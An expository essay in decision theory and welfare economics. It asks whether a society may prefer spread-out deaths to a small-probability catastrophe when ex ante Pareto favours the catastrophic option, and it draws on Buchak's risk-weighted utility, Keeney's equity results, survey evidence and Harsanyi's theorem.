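# Societal Risk Aversion and Ex Ante Pareto When a Catastrophic Risk Is Small for Each Person

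## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Societal risk aversion means giving extra weight, in public decisions, to outcomes that are worse for the group as a whole. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when nuclear engineers argued that a public that put up with daily hazards but worried about possible disasters must be averse to catastrophe as such. This aversion becomes hard to defend, despite its resemblance to ordinary prudence, when the risk of a catastrophe leaves no individual with worse prospects than she would have had anyway.

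Suppose a town of 1,000 people must choose between two options. Under the common-fate option, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that everyone lives. Under the spread-out option, exactly 100 people die, chosen by a fair lottery. Welfare measures how good an outcome is for a person. Let it be 0 for anyone who dies and 1 for anyone who lives.

| | Common-fate option | Spread-out option |
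|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the town | 1,000 with a chance of 10%, otherwise none | 100 for certain |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Each person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |

A person's exposure is the probability that she suffers the loss under an option. Here it is 10% under both options. Her prospect is the list of outcomes she might get, with their probabilities. Under both options, she has a 0.1 probability of welfare 0 and a 0.9 probability of welfare 1. Groups also face prospects, and the town's two prospects are very different because one includes an outcome in which the town ends.

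Many people would call the common-fate option worse, though surveys suggest that fewer do than one might expect. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference, among options with equal expected deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls vary less. Of the nineteen survey results they tabulate, three point to catastrophe aversion, thirteen point to the opposite preference, and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 20% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

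One of the three exceptions is close to the running pair. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population with independent risks of the same size for everybody. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 subjects approved of the certain loss in a group of 100, though 42 of 53 preferred the gamble in a later replication. All of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, most of it concerns fewer than 1,000 lives, and the answers depend heavily on the wording, so we can learn little from it about how people would judge the loss of a whole community. Still, we cannot treat catastrophe aversion as common ground that a theory of public choice merely has to accommodate; it needs an argument.

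The argument also needs a case that isolates the correlation of the deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they split up, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is one chance in four that they all die. This is a small version of the running pair, and Schelling wanted the family on one plane because flying together nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. But once we count grief as a loss to the people who grieve, splitting up gives each member of the family a worse prospect, so the options no longer differ only in how the deaths are correlated. The same problem arises if we count harms that favour spreading the deaths out, such as the collapse of institutions around the few who survive a disaster. In the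 running pair everyone who lives has welfare 1, whatever happens to the others, so any remaining preference for the spread-out option must be a preference about the total.

### Expected utility

The orthodox way to value a prospect is by its expected utility. To calculate this, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the person values it) by the outcome's probability, then add up the results. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician has utility 10, success as a lawyer has utility 1, and failure at either has utility 0. The probability of success is 0.99 for law school and 0.1 for music school. The expected utility of law school is 0.99 and that of music school is 1, so a person who maximizes expected utility chooses music school.

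If we take utility to be welfare, each option gives a resident of the town an expected utility of (0.1)(0) + (0.9)(1) = 0.9.

### Ex ante Pareto

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that an option is better if it gives every person a better prospect. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) states that we ought to choose one prospect over another if everyone would rationally prefer it, given a shared and reasonable attitude to risk and shared probabilities. Requiring shared probabilities excludes cases where people agree on an option only because they disagree about the odds.

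As described so far, the town's choice does not trigger the principle, since nobody's prospect is better under either option. Change one number, however, and it does. Let the chance that everyone dies under the common-fate option be 9% instead of 10%. Each resident now has a 91% chance of living if the town takes the common-fate option and a 90% chance if it holds the lottery. A town that still holds the lottery violates ex ante Pareto. And it very likely would still hold the lottery, if it thought the original choice was clear: someone who finds a 10% chance of losing everybody much worse than the certain loss of a tenth will hardly change her mind over one percentage point. (Nebel also uses a strengthened version, on which it is permissible to choose either of two prospects when everyone would rationally be indifferent between them. That version covers the original pair directly.)

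In the 9% version, every resident will prefer the common-fate option, however cautious they are, because it makes each of them more likely to reach welfare 1 and no more likely to end up with anything worse than 0. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. Nebel, who builds an example with the same feature, remarks that every plausible decision theory he knows of favours the dominant prospect.

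The appeal of ex ante Pareto is easiest to see if we imagine the officials explaining their choice of the lottery to a resident who wants to know why her chance of dying is higher than it had to be. Ordinarily they could answer that somebody else needed the protection more. Here they can't, because every other resident has the same complaint. A choice that is worse in prospect for every person, Nebel writes, "cannot be justified to anyone, let alone everyone." Even a person who had no idea which resident she would turn out to be would know that the lottery was worse for her, because it is worse for every resident.

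This is a powerful thought, but ex ante Pareto is not a truism. Nebel points out that many egalitarians think inequality is bad even when it is bad for no one in particular. Someone with such impersonal values can see why they must sometimes outweigh individuals' interests. A defender of societal risk aversion might hope to explain in a similar way why avoiding catastrophe can outweigh those interests.

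### The risk function

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak denies that rationality requires this. On her view, two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably disagree about how much weight to give the bad possibilities relative to the good ones.

Her rule for valuing a prospect, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), works as follows. Arrange the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. The person gets at least u₁ for certain, so u₁ counts in full. Each further step up the list is a benefit that she may or may not obtain. Let pₖ be the probability of doing at least as well as uₖ. We pass that probability through a risk function, r, and multiply the result by the size of the step:

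REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r assigns each probability a number between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never decreases as the probability rises. If r(x) = x, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(x) = x², the person is risk-avoidant, meaning that she gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability.

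For a resident with r(x) = x², the worst outcome is 0, which contributes nothing. The only step up is from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Her probability of getting at least 1 is 0.9, and r(0.9) = 0.81, so her REU is 0 + (0.81)(1) = 0.81. Death now has a weight of 0.19 in her assessment, nearly double its probability of 0.1.

A gamble with more outcomes takes more steps to evaluate. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers someone who could leave a dull, stable job, with a certain utility of 4, to join a start-up. The start-up might give her utility 1 (probability 0.2), 4 (0.5), 6 (0.29) or 7 (0.01). Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify leaving. Now let r(x) = x². She gets 1 for sure; she has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, which has weight 0.64; a 30% chance of at least another 2, with weight 0.09; and a 1% chance of 1 more, with weight 0.0001. The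 total is 3.1001, which is less than 4, so she should stay. With the same risk function, Buchak's other character should choose law school, by 0.9801 to 0.1, and should do so even if success in music were worth 90.

The function r describes how a person trades off prudence, making sure that the worst possibilities are not too bad, against venturesomeness, making sure that the best are as good as possible. It does not measure how much she dislikes a separate thing called risk, since Buchak is explicit that all the value lies in the outcomes. A wide range of trade-offs is reasonable, so we need to decide whose to use when we choose for someone else. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, in brief, we use that person's own if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant reasonable one. We can postpone that question in the running pair, because both options are worth r(0.9) to a resident whatever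 her r is.

### Two sources of risk aversion in a person

People turn down gambles for different reasons. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes Alice and Bob, who would each rather have $50 than a coin-flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so her caution comes from the diminishing value of outcomes. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. The risk function represents this second kind of caution. If Bob's utility is the number of dollars and r(x) = x², the coin-flip is worth (0.5)²(100) = 25 to him, half as much as the sure $50.

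Expected utility theory, on its usual reading, can explain risk aversion only in Alice's way, so it must represent Bob as though money mattered less and less to him as he got more of it. This gets his choice right but has consequences for other choices. Buchak cites a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that someone, however rich or poor she is, refuses a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. If diminishing value is the whole explanation, she must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all, which practically nobody would do.

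The preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described are a second problem for expected utility theory. Most people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Most would also take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to $0, $1 million and $5 million makes both choices maximize expected utility. Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that a risk-avoidant risk function can fit both.

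Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that expected utility theory is less restrictive than this. Even within the theory, they say, a person's attitude to risk depends on an attitude to "pure risk" as well as on the diminishing value of money, and the two are independent. If Alaoui and Penta are right, Bob may not need a new decision theory, though his case still differs from Alice's.

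Alice's kind of caution has no effect in the running pair, because there are only two welfare levels and the value of further gains can diminish only when there are at least three. Bob's kind can lower a resident's valuation from 0.9 to 0.81, but it does so equally for both options. So no attitude a resident might take to her own risk gives her a reason to prefer one option to the other.

### Risk aversion in a society

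Suppose now that the town itself is cautious, so its officials value each outcome by its average welfare and apply r(x) = x² to the town's prospect. The lottery, which spreads the risk out, yields an average of 0.9 for certain, so it is worth 0.9. The common-fate option yields 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The officials therefore prefer the lottery, and they still do in the 9% version, where the common-fate option is worth 0.91² = 0.8281. But in that version, each resident who applies the same function and probabilities to her own prospect prefers the common-fate option, because she values it at 0.8281 and the lottery at 0.81.

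There is more than one way for a society to be averse to bad totals. Ralph Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, gave an early formal definition of catastrophe aversion in terms of a utility function over the number of fatalities. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, use the square of the death toll as an example of such a function. On that measure the common-fate option has an expected badness of (0.1)(1,000²) = 100,000 and the spread-out option a badness of 100² = 10,000. Here the officials are more like Alice than like Bob: each additional death is worse the more deaths accompany it, and they weight outcomes by their plain probabilities. (Rank-weighted utilitarianism, which gives more weight to people who are worse off than others, brings in a further concern with inequality.)

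When the town is cautious about its total, the caution may protect nobody, whereas a person's caution about her own death protects someone who would otherwise be at greater risk. Nebel describes rules that are cautious about the total as averse to "risks that are faced by society but not by any individual." This difference limits an analogy drawn by the economist Martin Weitzman, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote. He considers the problem of a society that pays to reduce the probability of its own catastrophic demise "conceptually analogous" to that of a person who pays to reduce the probability of her own death.

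Can a society defend that sort of aversion when the option it rejects gives no one a greater risk, and perhaps gives everyone a slightly smaller one? The residents' own caution cannot justify it, because every risk function gives a resident the same value for both options in the original pair. Harms to survivors cannot justify it either, because they would already have made someone's prospects worse. A defender must hold either that a bad total matters apart from its effect on anyone's prospects, or that those who choose on other people's behalf are not always bound by a preference that all those people share.

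## Working out each person's risk and how the losses are linked

Either defence is needed only if the rejected option leaves everyone with a prospect at least as good. In the town we could read this off a table. With a real technology somebody has to establish it, and the first step is to list the available options and record each person's risk and the probability of each possible death toll under each one. Both entries are needed because two options can match exactly on one and differ greatly on the other.

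### A 1 in 1,000 chance of 80 million deaths

Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1% of the world's 8 billion people, and nobody can tell in advance which 1% it would be. If the disaster happens, 80 million people die. A given person dies only if the disaster happens and she is among the 1%, so her risk of dying is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that risk by 8 billion people gives 80,000 expected deaths.

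Suppose also that the new technology would replace an older one, which does the same job and kills people in unconnected accidents. Each person's risk of dying in one of these accidents is also 1 in 100,000. Because there are so many independent risks, the total number of deaths is very predictable, with a probability above 99.9% of falling between 79,000 and 81,000. The other two options are to do without both technologies or to redesign the new one so that the chance of disaster falls to 1 in 10,000.

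| Option | Each person's exposure | Expected deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the new technology | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 80 million with a chance of 0.1%, otherwise none |
| Keep the older technology | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Very close to 80,000, almost certainly |
| Do without both | 0 | 0 | None |
| Release after a redesign | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 80 million with a chance of 0.01%, otherwise none |

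Releasing the new technology is a common-fate option, and keeping the older one is a spread-out option. The release has a far worse worst case, but it also has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody, whereas the older technology is almost certain to kill someone.

Any two people's deaths are only weakly linked. Under the older technology, the chance that two given strangers both die is 1/100,000 squared, or 1 in 10 billion. Under the release it is about 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million. That is a thousand times higher, but the correlation between the two deaths is still only about 0.01. Across 8 billion people, this correlation raises the standard deviation of the death toll from under 300 to about 2.5 million, though an analyst who looked at only a few people at a time would probably dismiss it.

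For two people whose exposures stay fixed, Bernard and colleagues prove that a higher correlation, a higher chance of dying together and a more catastrophic distribution of deaths are equivalent. This equivalence fails for three or more people. They construct cases in which the risks are dependent even though every pair has zero correlation. So the analyst has to work out what could kill many people at once, because a table of correlations may not reveal it.

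### What "no extra risk" might mean

An official who says that the release puts no one at extra risk could mean that each person's risk is no higher than under the alternative. This is true if the alternative is the older technology. If the two technologies are equally useful, each person's prospect is the same. If the new one is even slightly more useful to everybody, everybody's prospect is better, so ex ante Pareto favours the release, and a society that refuses it because of the 80 million violates the principle.

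Or the official could mean that the benefits make up for the added exposure. Compared with doing without both technologies, each person's exposure rises from zero to 1 in 100,000. Rheinberger and Treich report that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency was using a value of about $8 million per statistical life, a figure meant to reflect how people trade income against small risks of death. At that rate, a benefit worth $80 would make up for each person's exposure. The benefit she needs also depends on her attitude to risk. If we set the value of her life at 1 and the value of death at 0, someone who maximizes expected utility needs a benefit of about 0.00001, to be enjoyed if she survives. Someone with the risk function r(x) = x² needs about twice as much. A useful technology might well provide either of these small benefits.

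The release has to provide benefits to each person, however, and the usual economic test doesn't require this. *Murdering Statistical Lives* (Linnerooth, 1982) explains that the Kaldor compensation rule, which underlies cost-benefit analysis, requires only that those who gain from a project could compensate those who lose, not that they actually do. A release can pass that test while leaving a billion people with a small risk and no benefit, which makes their prospects worse.

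People also disagree about whether money is enough even when it is paid. Linnerooth reports the philosopher John Broome's objection that a project causing deaths looks affordable only because nobody yet knows who will die. Once we knew, no sum would be enough for the victims, so valuing the project favourably in advance exploits our ignorance. Linnerooth partly agrees. Money is worth little to a dying person, except for what she can leave to others, so the price she puts on her safety rises steeply as her risk becomes large and stops being a good guide to what her life is worth to her. But Linnerooth thinks that valuing risks in advance is legitimate when they are small. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is surely small enough, so the official's appeal to benefits can succeed, provided that the benefits reach everyone.

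Finally, the official might mean only that the added exposure is too small for anyone to notice. That is no evidence that the release is as good for each person as the alternative. If a person's exposure rises by 1 in 100,000 and she gets nothing in return, her prospect is worse, though she may never think about the difference. When this is true of everybody, ex ante Pareto counts against the release.

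Small individual risks can also add up to many expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers an experiment with a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people. Each person's risk of death is 1 in 50 million, which most of us would ignore in any other setting, but the expected number of deaths is 120. The paper argues that this risk is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120 people, and that expected deaths would have to be considerably below one for the risk to be negligible. It assumes that a gamble with deaths is never better than the certainty of the expected number of deaths. Someone who rejects that assumption can reject the comparison with 120 certain deaths, but still can't conclude that a risk makes no one worse off because it is too small for anyone to notice.

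### Choosing the baseline

Which of these claims the official can make depends on what she compares the release with. If she compares it with the older technology, she can say that no one bears extra risk, because exposure is equal. If she compares it with having neither technology, people do bear extra risk, and she has to appeal to benefits. If the redesign is feasible, releasing the original version gives everyone ten times the necessary exposure, so everyone has reason to complain unless the redesign makes them worse off in some other way.

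Delay is harder to place, because people go on dying while they wait. Imagine that a delay would halve the chance of disaster to 1 in 2,000, which brings the new technology's expected deaths down to 40,000. Meanwhile the older technology stays in use. If it kills 30,000 people during the delay, the total is 70,000 and each person's exposure is about 0.9 in 100,000, so waiting makes everyone safer. If it kills 50,000, exposure is about 1.1 in 100,000, and waiting makes everyone less safe, although it still halves the chance of losing 80 million people. (With advanced AI, the corresponding question is how much of our ordinary mortality belongs in the baseline.)

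Ex ante Pareto compares options two at a time, so it doesn't need a privileged baseline, but it does need the full list of available options. Suppose officials refuse the release and someone accuses them of sacrificing everyone's safety to an obsession with the worst case. If they chose the redesign instead, the accusation fails, because the redesign gave each person a better prospect than either technology would have.

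### People whom the average hides

The 1 in 100,000 figure depends on nobody knowing which 1% would die. Suppose instead that the disaster would kill exactly the 1% of humanity who have a certain genetic condition. Those 80 million people would each have an exposure of 1 in 1,000, and everyone else would have none. The distribution of total deaths is unchanged, so expected deaths are still 80,000 and average exposure is still 1 in 100,000. But the exposure of people with the condition is now 100 times what it would be with the older technology. If the two technologies are otherwise equally useful, the release gives those people a worse prospect and everyone else a better one, so ex ante Pareto doesn't rank the two options.

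Keeney's second paper of 1980, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, starts from projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk and a different group gets the benefits. Linnerooth imagines an oil-fired plant that pollutes the region's air and exposes its workers to serious accidents. There is enough money to clean the air or protect the workers, but not both. Cleaner air would save more years of life, but each worker faces more danger than each resident. She borrows a simplified version of this choice from Keeney. In one group of ten people, two each have a 10% risk of death, and in another group of ten, four each have a 5% risk. Nobody else in either group is at risk. Each group has 0.2 expected deaths and an average risk of 2%, so an official who looks only at those figures must be indifferent between removing the first group's risks and removing the second's.

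Linnerooth notes that the U.K. National Radiation Protection Board argued for spending more to avoid a given collective dose of radiation when fewer people each received a larger share of it. Such a policy accepts some additional deaths overall to protect the people most at risk.

### Equal risks against catastrophe avoidance

If we care about people whose risk is above the average, we will want to make exposures more equal. Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that wanting more equal exposures conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes.

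A case with two people is enough to see why. Ann is certain to die and Ben is certain to live, so there will be exactly one death. We could instead give each of them an independent 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 1/4 chance that nobody dies, a 1/2 chance that one person does, and a 1/4 chance that both do. Let u(d) be the value we place on an outcome with d deaths. If we prefer the equal risks, then

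¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). And this says that we would rather have an even chance of no deaths or two deaths than one death for certain. A catastrophe-averse person has the opposite preference. So if all we value is a function of the number of deaths, we can't favour equal risks here and be catastrophe-averse as well.

Moving only part of the way towards equal risks also raises the chance that both people die. Suppose Ann's risk is p, Ben's is a lower risk q, and an amount δ is moved from her to him, leaving his risk no higher than hers. If the risks are independent before and after, the chance that both die rises from pq to (p − δ)(q + δ), an increase of δ(p − q − δ), which is positive. In Keeney's groups of ten, the chance of more than one death is 1% when two people each have a 10% risk and about 1.4% when four people each have a 5% risk.

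Independence is essential to this result, and the disasters that worry people most are the ones in which risks are not independent. Bernard and colleagues take two people with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so that the chance of both dying is 1/8, and then equalize the risks at 3/8 each. If the same events kill both people, the chance of a double death rises to 3/8. If different events kill them, it falls to zero, and the fairer arrangement is also the less catastrophic one. Ann and Ben could likewise toss a coin to decide who dies. Each would have a 50% risk, and there would never be two deaths. (A value function that looks only at the number of deaths can't register the improvement, since it treats the coin toss and the certain death of Ann alike.)

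New technologies can have the opposite effect. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which makes the risks of driving more equal by narrowing the gap between good and bad drivers. But a software bug could make the system fail in every car on the same day. People's risks become both more equal and more dependent, and both changes can make the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

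In our case of the 80 million, Keeney's conflict gives no help to either side. Exposure is already equal under the release and equal under the older technology, just as it was in the town. Someone who rejects the release for fear of catastrophe does not have to give up any equality of exposure to do so, and someone who accepts it can't claim that she is sharing the risk more fairly. (They may still disagree about fairness in the outcome, since a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody worse off than anybody else. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, by Keeney and Winkler, separates this sort of equity from equity in the risks themselves.)

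### How risk analysts build in catastrophe avoidance

Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral about catastrophes. It multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, so at $8 million per life, the expected loss is $640 billion for both the release and the older technology. Many regulators also limit individual risk, but these limits treat the two options the same because each person's exposure is the same under both.

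To tell them apart, a regulator needs a criterion for societal risk. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the most common one uses a frequency-number diagram, which plots how often accidents kill at least d people against d, on logarithmic axes. The regulator draws a sloping line across the diagram and treats anything above it as intolerable. If an accident kills a thousand times as many people, it has to be a thousand times rarer when the slope is 1 (ignoring the minus sign) and a million times rarer when the slope is 2. The disaster in our case kills a thousand times as many people as the older technology and is a thousand times less likely, so the two options fare equally under a slope of 1, and the release fares worse under any steeper slope.

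Another method gives a toll of d deaths a badness of d^γ and takes the average. The release is then 1,000^(γ−1) times as bad as the older technology, or 1,000 times as bad if γ = 2. Another rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths. If the multiple is 2, the release scores about 5.1 million and the older technology about 80,600.

The results of these methods depend on a number that the regulator has to choose, and the methods give her no basis for choosing it. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such criteria lack a good theoretical foundation, and they seem right. She might hope to get the number from the public instead. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, like the nuclear engineers of that decade, thought the public was averse to catastrophe, even where small accidents did much more harm in total.

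### What people prefer when asked

The surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review mostly point the other way. The best known is the disease problem of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people will die. Under the other, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. When the results were described as deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble, which is the more catastrophic option. When the same results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. James Druckman later stated both the deaths and the lives saved in each option, and 43% chose the certain outcome, leaving a modest majority for the gamble. These shifts strongly suggest that many respondents had no settled view.

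Baruch Fischhoff still described the outcomes as deaths but varied the numbers and probabilities. In every version, at least 70% of his subjects chose the gamble. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% preferred to reduce the small ones, although reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

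In his own study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimates γ at 0.84, so one accident with 100 deaths counts for about as much as 48 accidents with one death each. With that value, the release would be only a third as bad as the older technology. We shouldn't take this result very seriously, since the accidents in his study killed a handful of people and ours kills 80 million, but it is the opposite of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have predicted.

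A few studies do find catastrophe aversion. In one, 22 senior French administrators were strongly averse, though they were responsible for local safety and may have had their own positions in mind. Itaoka and colleagues asked people what they would pay to reduce risks from power generation, and found that they considered how many people would die in a nuclear accident but not how likely the accident was. In the third study, which Hammerton and colleagues designed to test Keeney's conflict directly, most respondents turned down independent risks that carried a 26% chance of two or more deaths. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, while administrators split evenly, with about 40% on each side and the rest indifferent.

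On balance, the evidence is clearly against catastrophe aversion, but some of the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. Keller and Sarin told 53 subjects about 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with too little serum to protect them fully. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% risk. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one subject chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses give the death toll a wider spread. But the spread is only slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 if the northerners get all the serum. It is hard to believe that anybody was responding to a difference of 0.04 deaths, and surely the subjects just thought that the southerners deserved some serum.

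Another reason the disease problem is a poor guide to our case is that its gamble can kill only one and a half times as many people as the certain outcome, whereas the release can kill a thousand times as many as the older technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses much larger numbers, comparing a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths, and 200 deaths for certain. He would give priority to the first, because losing most of a country's population seems to him much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, but he feared that many people would give it the lowest priority. Rheinberger and Treich classify the responses he reports as acceptance of catastrophe.

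How much weight these preferences deserve depends on the reasons for them. One explanation is that people feel less and less for each additional victim, so a thousand deaths strike them as much less than ten times as bad as a hundred. If that is why they accept catastrophes, they are failing to grasp how bad 80 million deaths would be, and a regulator has no reason to copy that failure. Another explanation is that people dislike dooming some so that others can live. Keller and Sarin asked their subjects which option was fairer as well as which they preferred, and the answers matched almost perfectly. This moral reason applies to our case, since keeping the older technology makes it practically certain that about 80,000 people will die while everyone else goes on as before. A third, less flattering explanation comes from Rheinberger's respondents, who said they would hold the planner accountable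 for a series of small accidents but would attribute a rare large one to chance.

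## Choosing a rule for combining persons and outcomes

A regulator who can't get the right degree of catastrophe aversion from surveys could try to derive it from general principles about how to combine people's interests. In the best-known attempt, the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person and society itself maximize expected utility, and society respects every preference that all its members share, then society must value outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the regulator accepts those premises, gives everyone the same weight, and counts only whether each person lives or dies, she must set γ at 1. She is then indifferent between a 1 in 1,000 chance of 80 million deaths and 80,000 deaths for certain.

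### Harsanyi's theorem

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state the theorem formally on the way to extending it to people who can't always decide between two gambles. Each person i has a utility function uᵢ and ranks prospects by their expected utility. Society does the same with a function u₀ of its own. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does society. It follows that

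u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β,

where β is a constant and no weight αᵢ is negative. As *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) notes, the weights are all positive if we adopt a stronger Pareto condition, on which society also prefers a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Neither condition makes the weights equal. For that we need anonymity, the principle that swapping which people hold which welfare levels does not change an outcome's value.

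In outline, the proof assumes that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. The social value of a prospect can therefore depend only on each person's expected utility from it. Now suppose a fair coin decides between two prospects. Each person's expected utility from the coin toss is halfway between her expected utilities from the two prospects, and the social value of the toss is halfway between their social values. So the function from individual expected utilities to social value must take midpoints to midpoints. Such a function has no curvature, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant.

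We can also argue in the other direction, as Kurata and Nakamura do for their extension. We write each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. The weighted sums of the individual lists form a cone. If society's list lies outside that cone, a flat surface separates the list from the cone, and we can use the surface's coefficients to construct two prospects on which society disagrees with everybody. Our town already gives us such a pair. Officials who minimize the expected square of the death toll do not add up the residents' utilities. In the 9% version, they give the common-fate option a badness of 90,000 and the lottery a badness of 10,000, so they choose the lottery, although every resident is safer under the common-fate option.

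The officials cannot get much catastrophe aversion by going against the residents only slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if violations of the Pareto conditions never exceed ε, society's utility function stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum. Suppose the officials give an outcome with d deaths the value 1 − (d/1,000)². Even the closest weighted sum differs from this by about 1/8 for some death tolls, so some violation must be about 1/4. We find it by comparing an even chance that everybody dies with the certain death of 500 people chosen by lottery. The officials value the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.75, but each resident faces a 50% risk of death either way.

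It is also because of this additive form that a utilitarian never has to decide whether to deal with persons or outcomes first. Let pₛ be the probability of outcome s, and let uᵢₛ be the welfare of person i in that outcome. Then

Σₛ pₛ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢₛ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ uᵢₛ.

We can list people's well-being in a table with a row for each person and a column for each outcome. An ex post rule first values each column for the whole group and then weighs the columns. An ex ante rule first values each row, as one person's prospect, and then adds up the rows. For a utilitarian, the two orders give the same answer, at least when the population is fixed, as Nebel notes. The answers can differ if the rule weights people or outcomes by rank, because a person's rank depends on how others fare in the same outcome, and an outcome's rank depends on the other possible outcomes.

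### Giving up a premise

Someone who rejects utilitarianism must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises. According to Nebel, most opponents of utilitarianism keep expected utility theory for individuals. Members of the ex ante school, following the economist Peter Diamond, reject the assumption that society maximizes expected utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) credits Sprumont with deriving an egalitarian rule after dropping this assumption. Members of the ex post school, such as the legal scholar Matthew Adler, deny that society must always promote people's expected interests.

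Nebel uses an example to show why a person who cares more about the worse off has to choose between giving them extra weight in each outcome and accepting every gamble that everyone wants. Two people can each have welfare 3 for certain, or they can toss a coin that leaves one of them with 8 and the other with 0. The coin toss gives each of them an expected welfare of 4, so they both want it if they maximize expected utility. Suppose society gives a weight of 3/4 to whoever is worse off and 1/4 to whoever is better off. However the coin lands, the outcome is worth (3/4)(0) + (1/4)(8) = 2, which is less than the certain option's value of 3. Society therefore refuses a gamble that both people want.

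The conflict disappears if the two people are as cautious about their own prospects as society is about inequality. With r(x) = x², a 50% chance of 8 is worth (0.5)²(8) = 2 to each of them, so they also prefer the certain 3. This is some reason to hope that REU and rank-weighted utilitarianism belong together, and Buchak argues that the second follows from the first.

### The argument from behind the veil

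Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed judging distributions by asking which one a person would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society she would be. Harsanyi assumed that she had an equal chance of being each person and could compare how good each life would be for the person living it. If she then maximizes expected utility, she chooses the distribution with the highest average utility, which gives a second argument for utilitarianism. Rawls denied that she could assign probabilities to her possible positions, and concluded that she would choose the distribution in which the worst position is as good as possible, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

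Buchak assumes without argument that Harsanyi is right about the probabilities and the comparisons of welfare, but she lets the person behind the veil maximize REU. Suppose a policy divides the population among the start-up job's four utilities in proportion to their probabilities, so that 20% of people have utility 1 and 80% have at least 4. From behind the veil, this policy looks like the job, and a policy that gives everyone 4 looks like staying put. So an expected utility maximizer chooses the unequal policy, and an REU maximizer with r(x) = x² chooses equality. A follower of maximin also chooses equality, because she values the unequal policy at 1.

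Since reasonable people have different risk functions, they could disagree behind the veil even though they face the same gamble. To settle whose attitude counts, Buchak considers how we choose for people we don't know well. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly help a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but if you don't know which he would choose, you should apply the ice. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, though, you should apply the heat. Cases like this are her evidence for the Risk Principle, whose default is the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude. If we attribute that attitude to everybody behind the veil, they will all agree.

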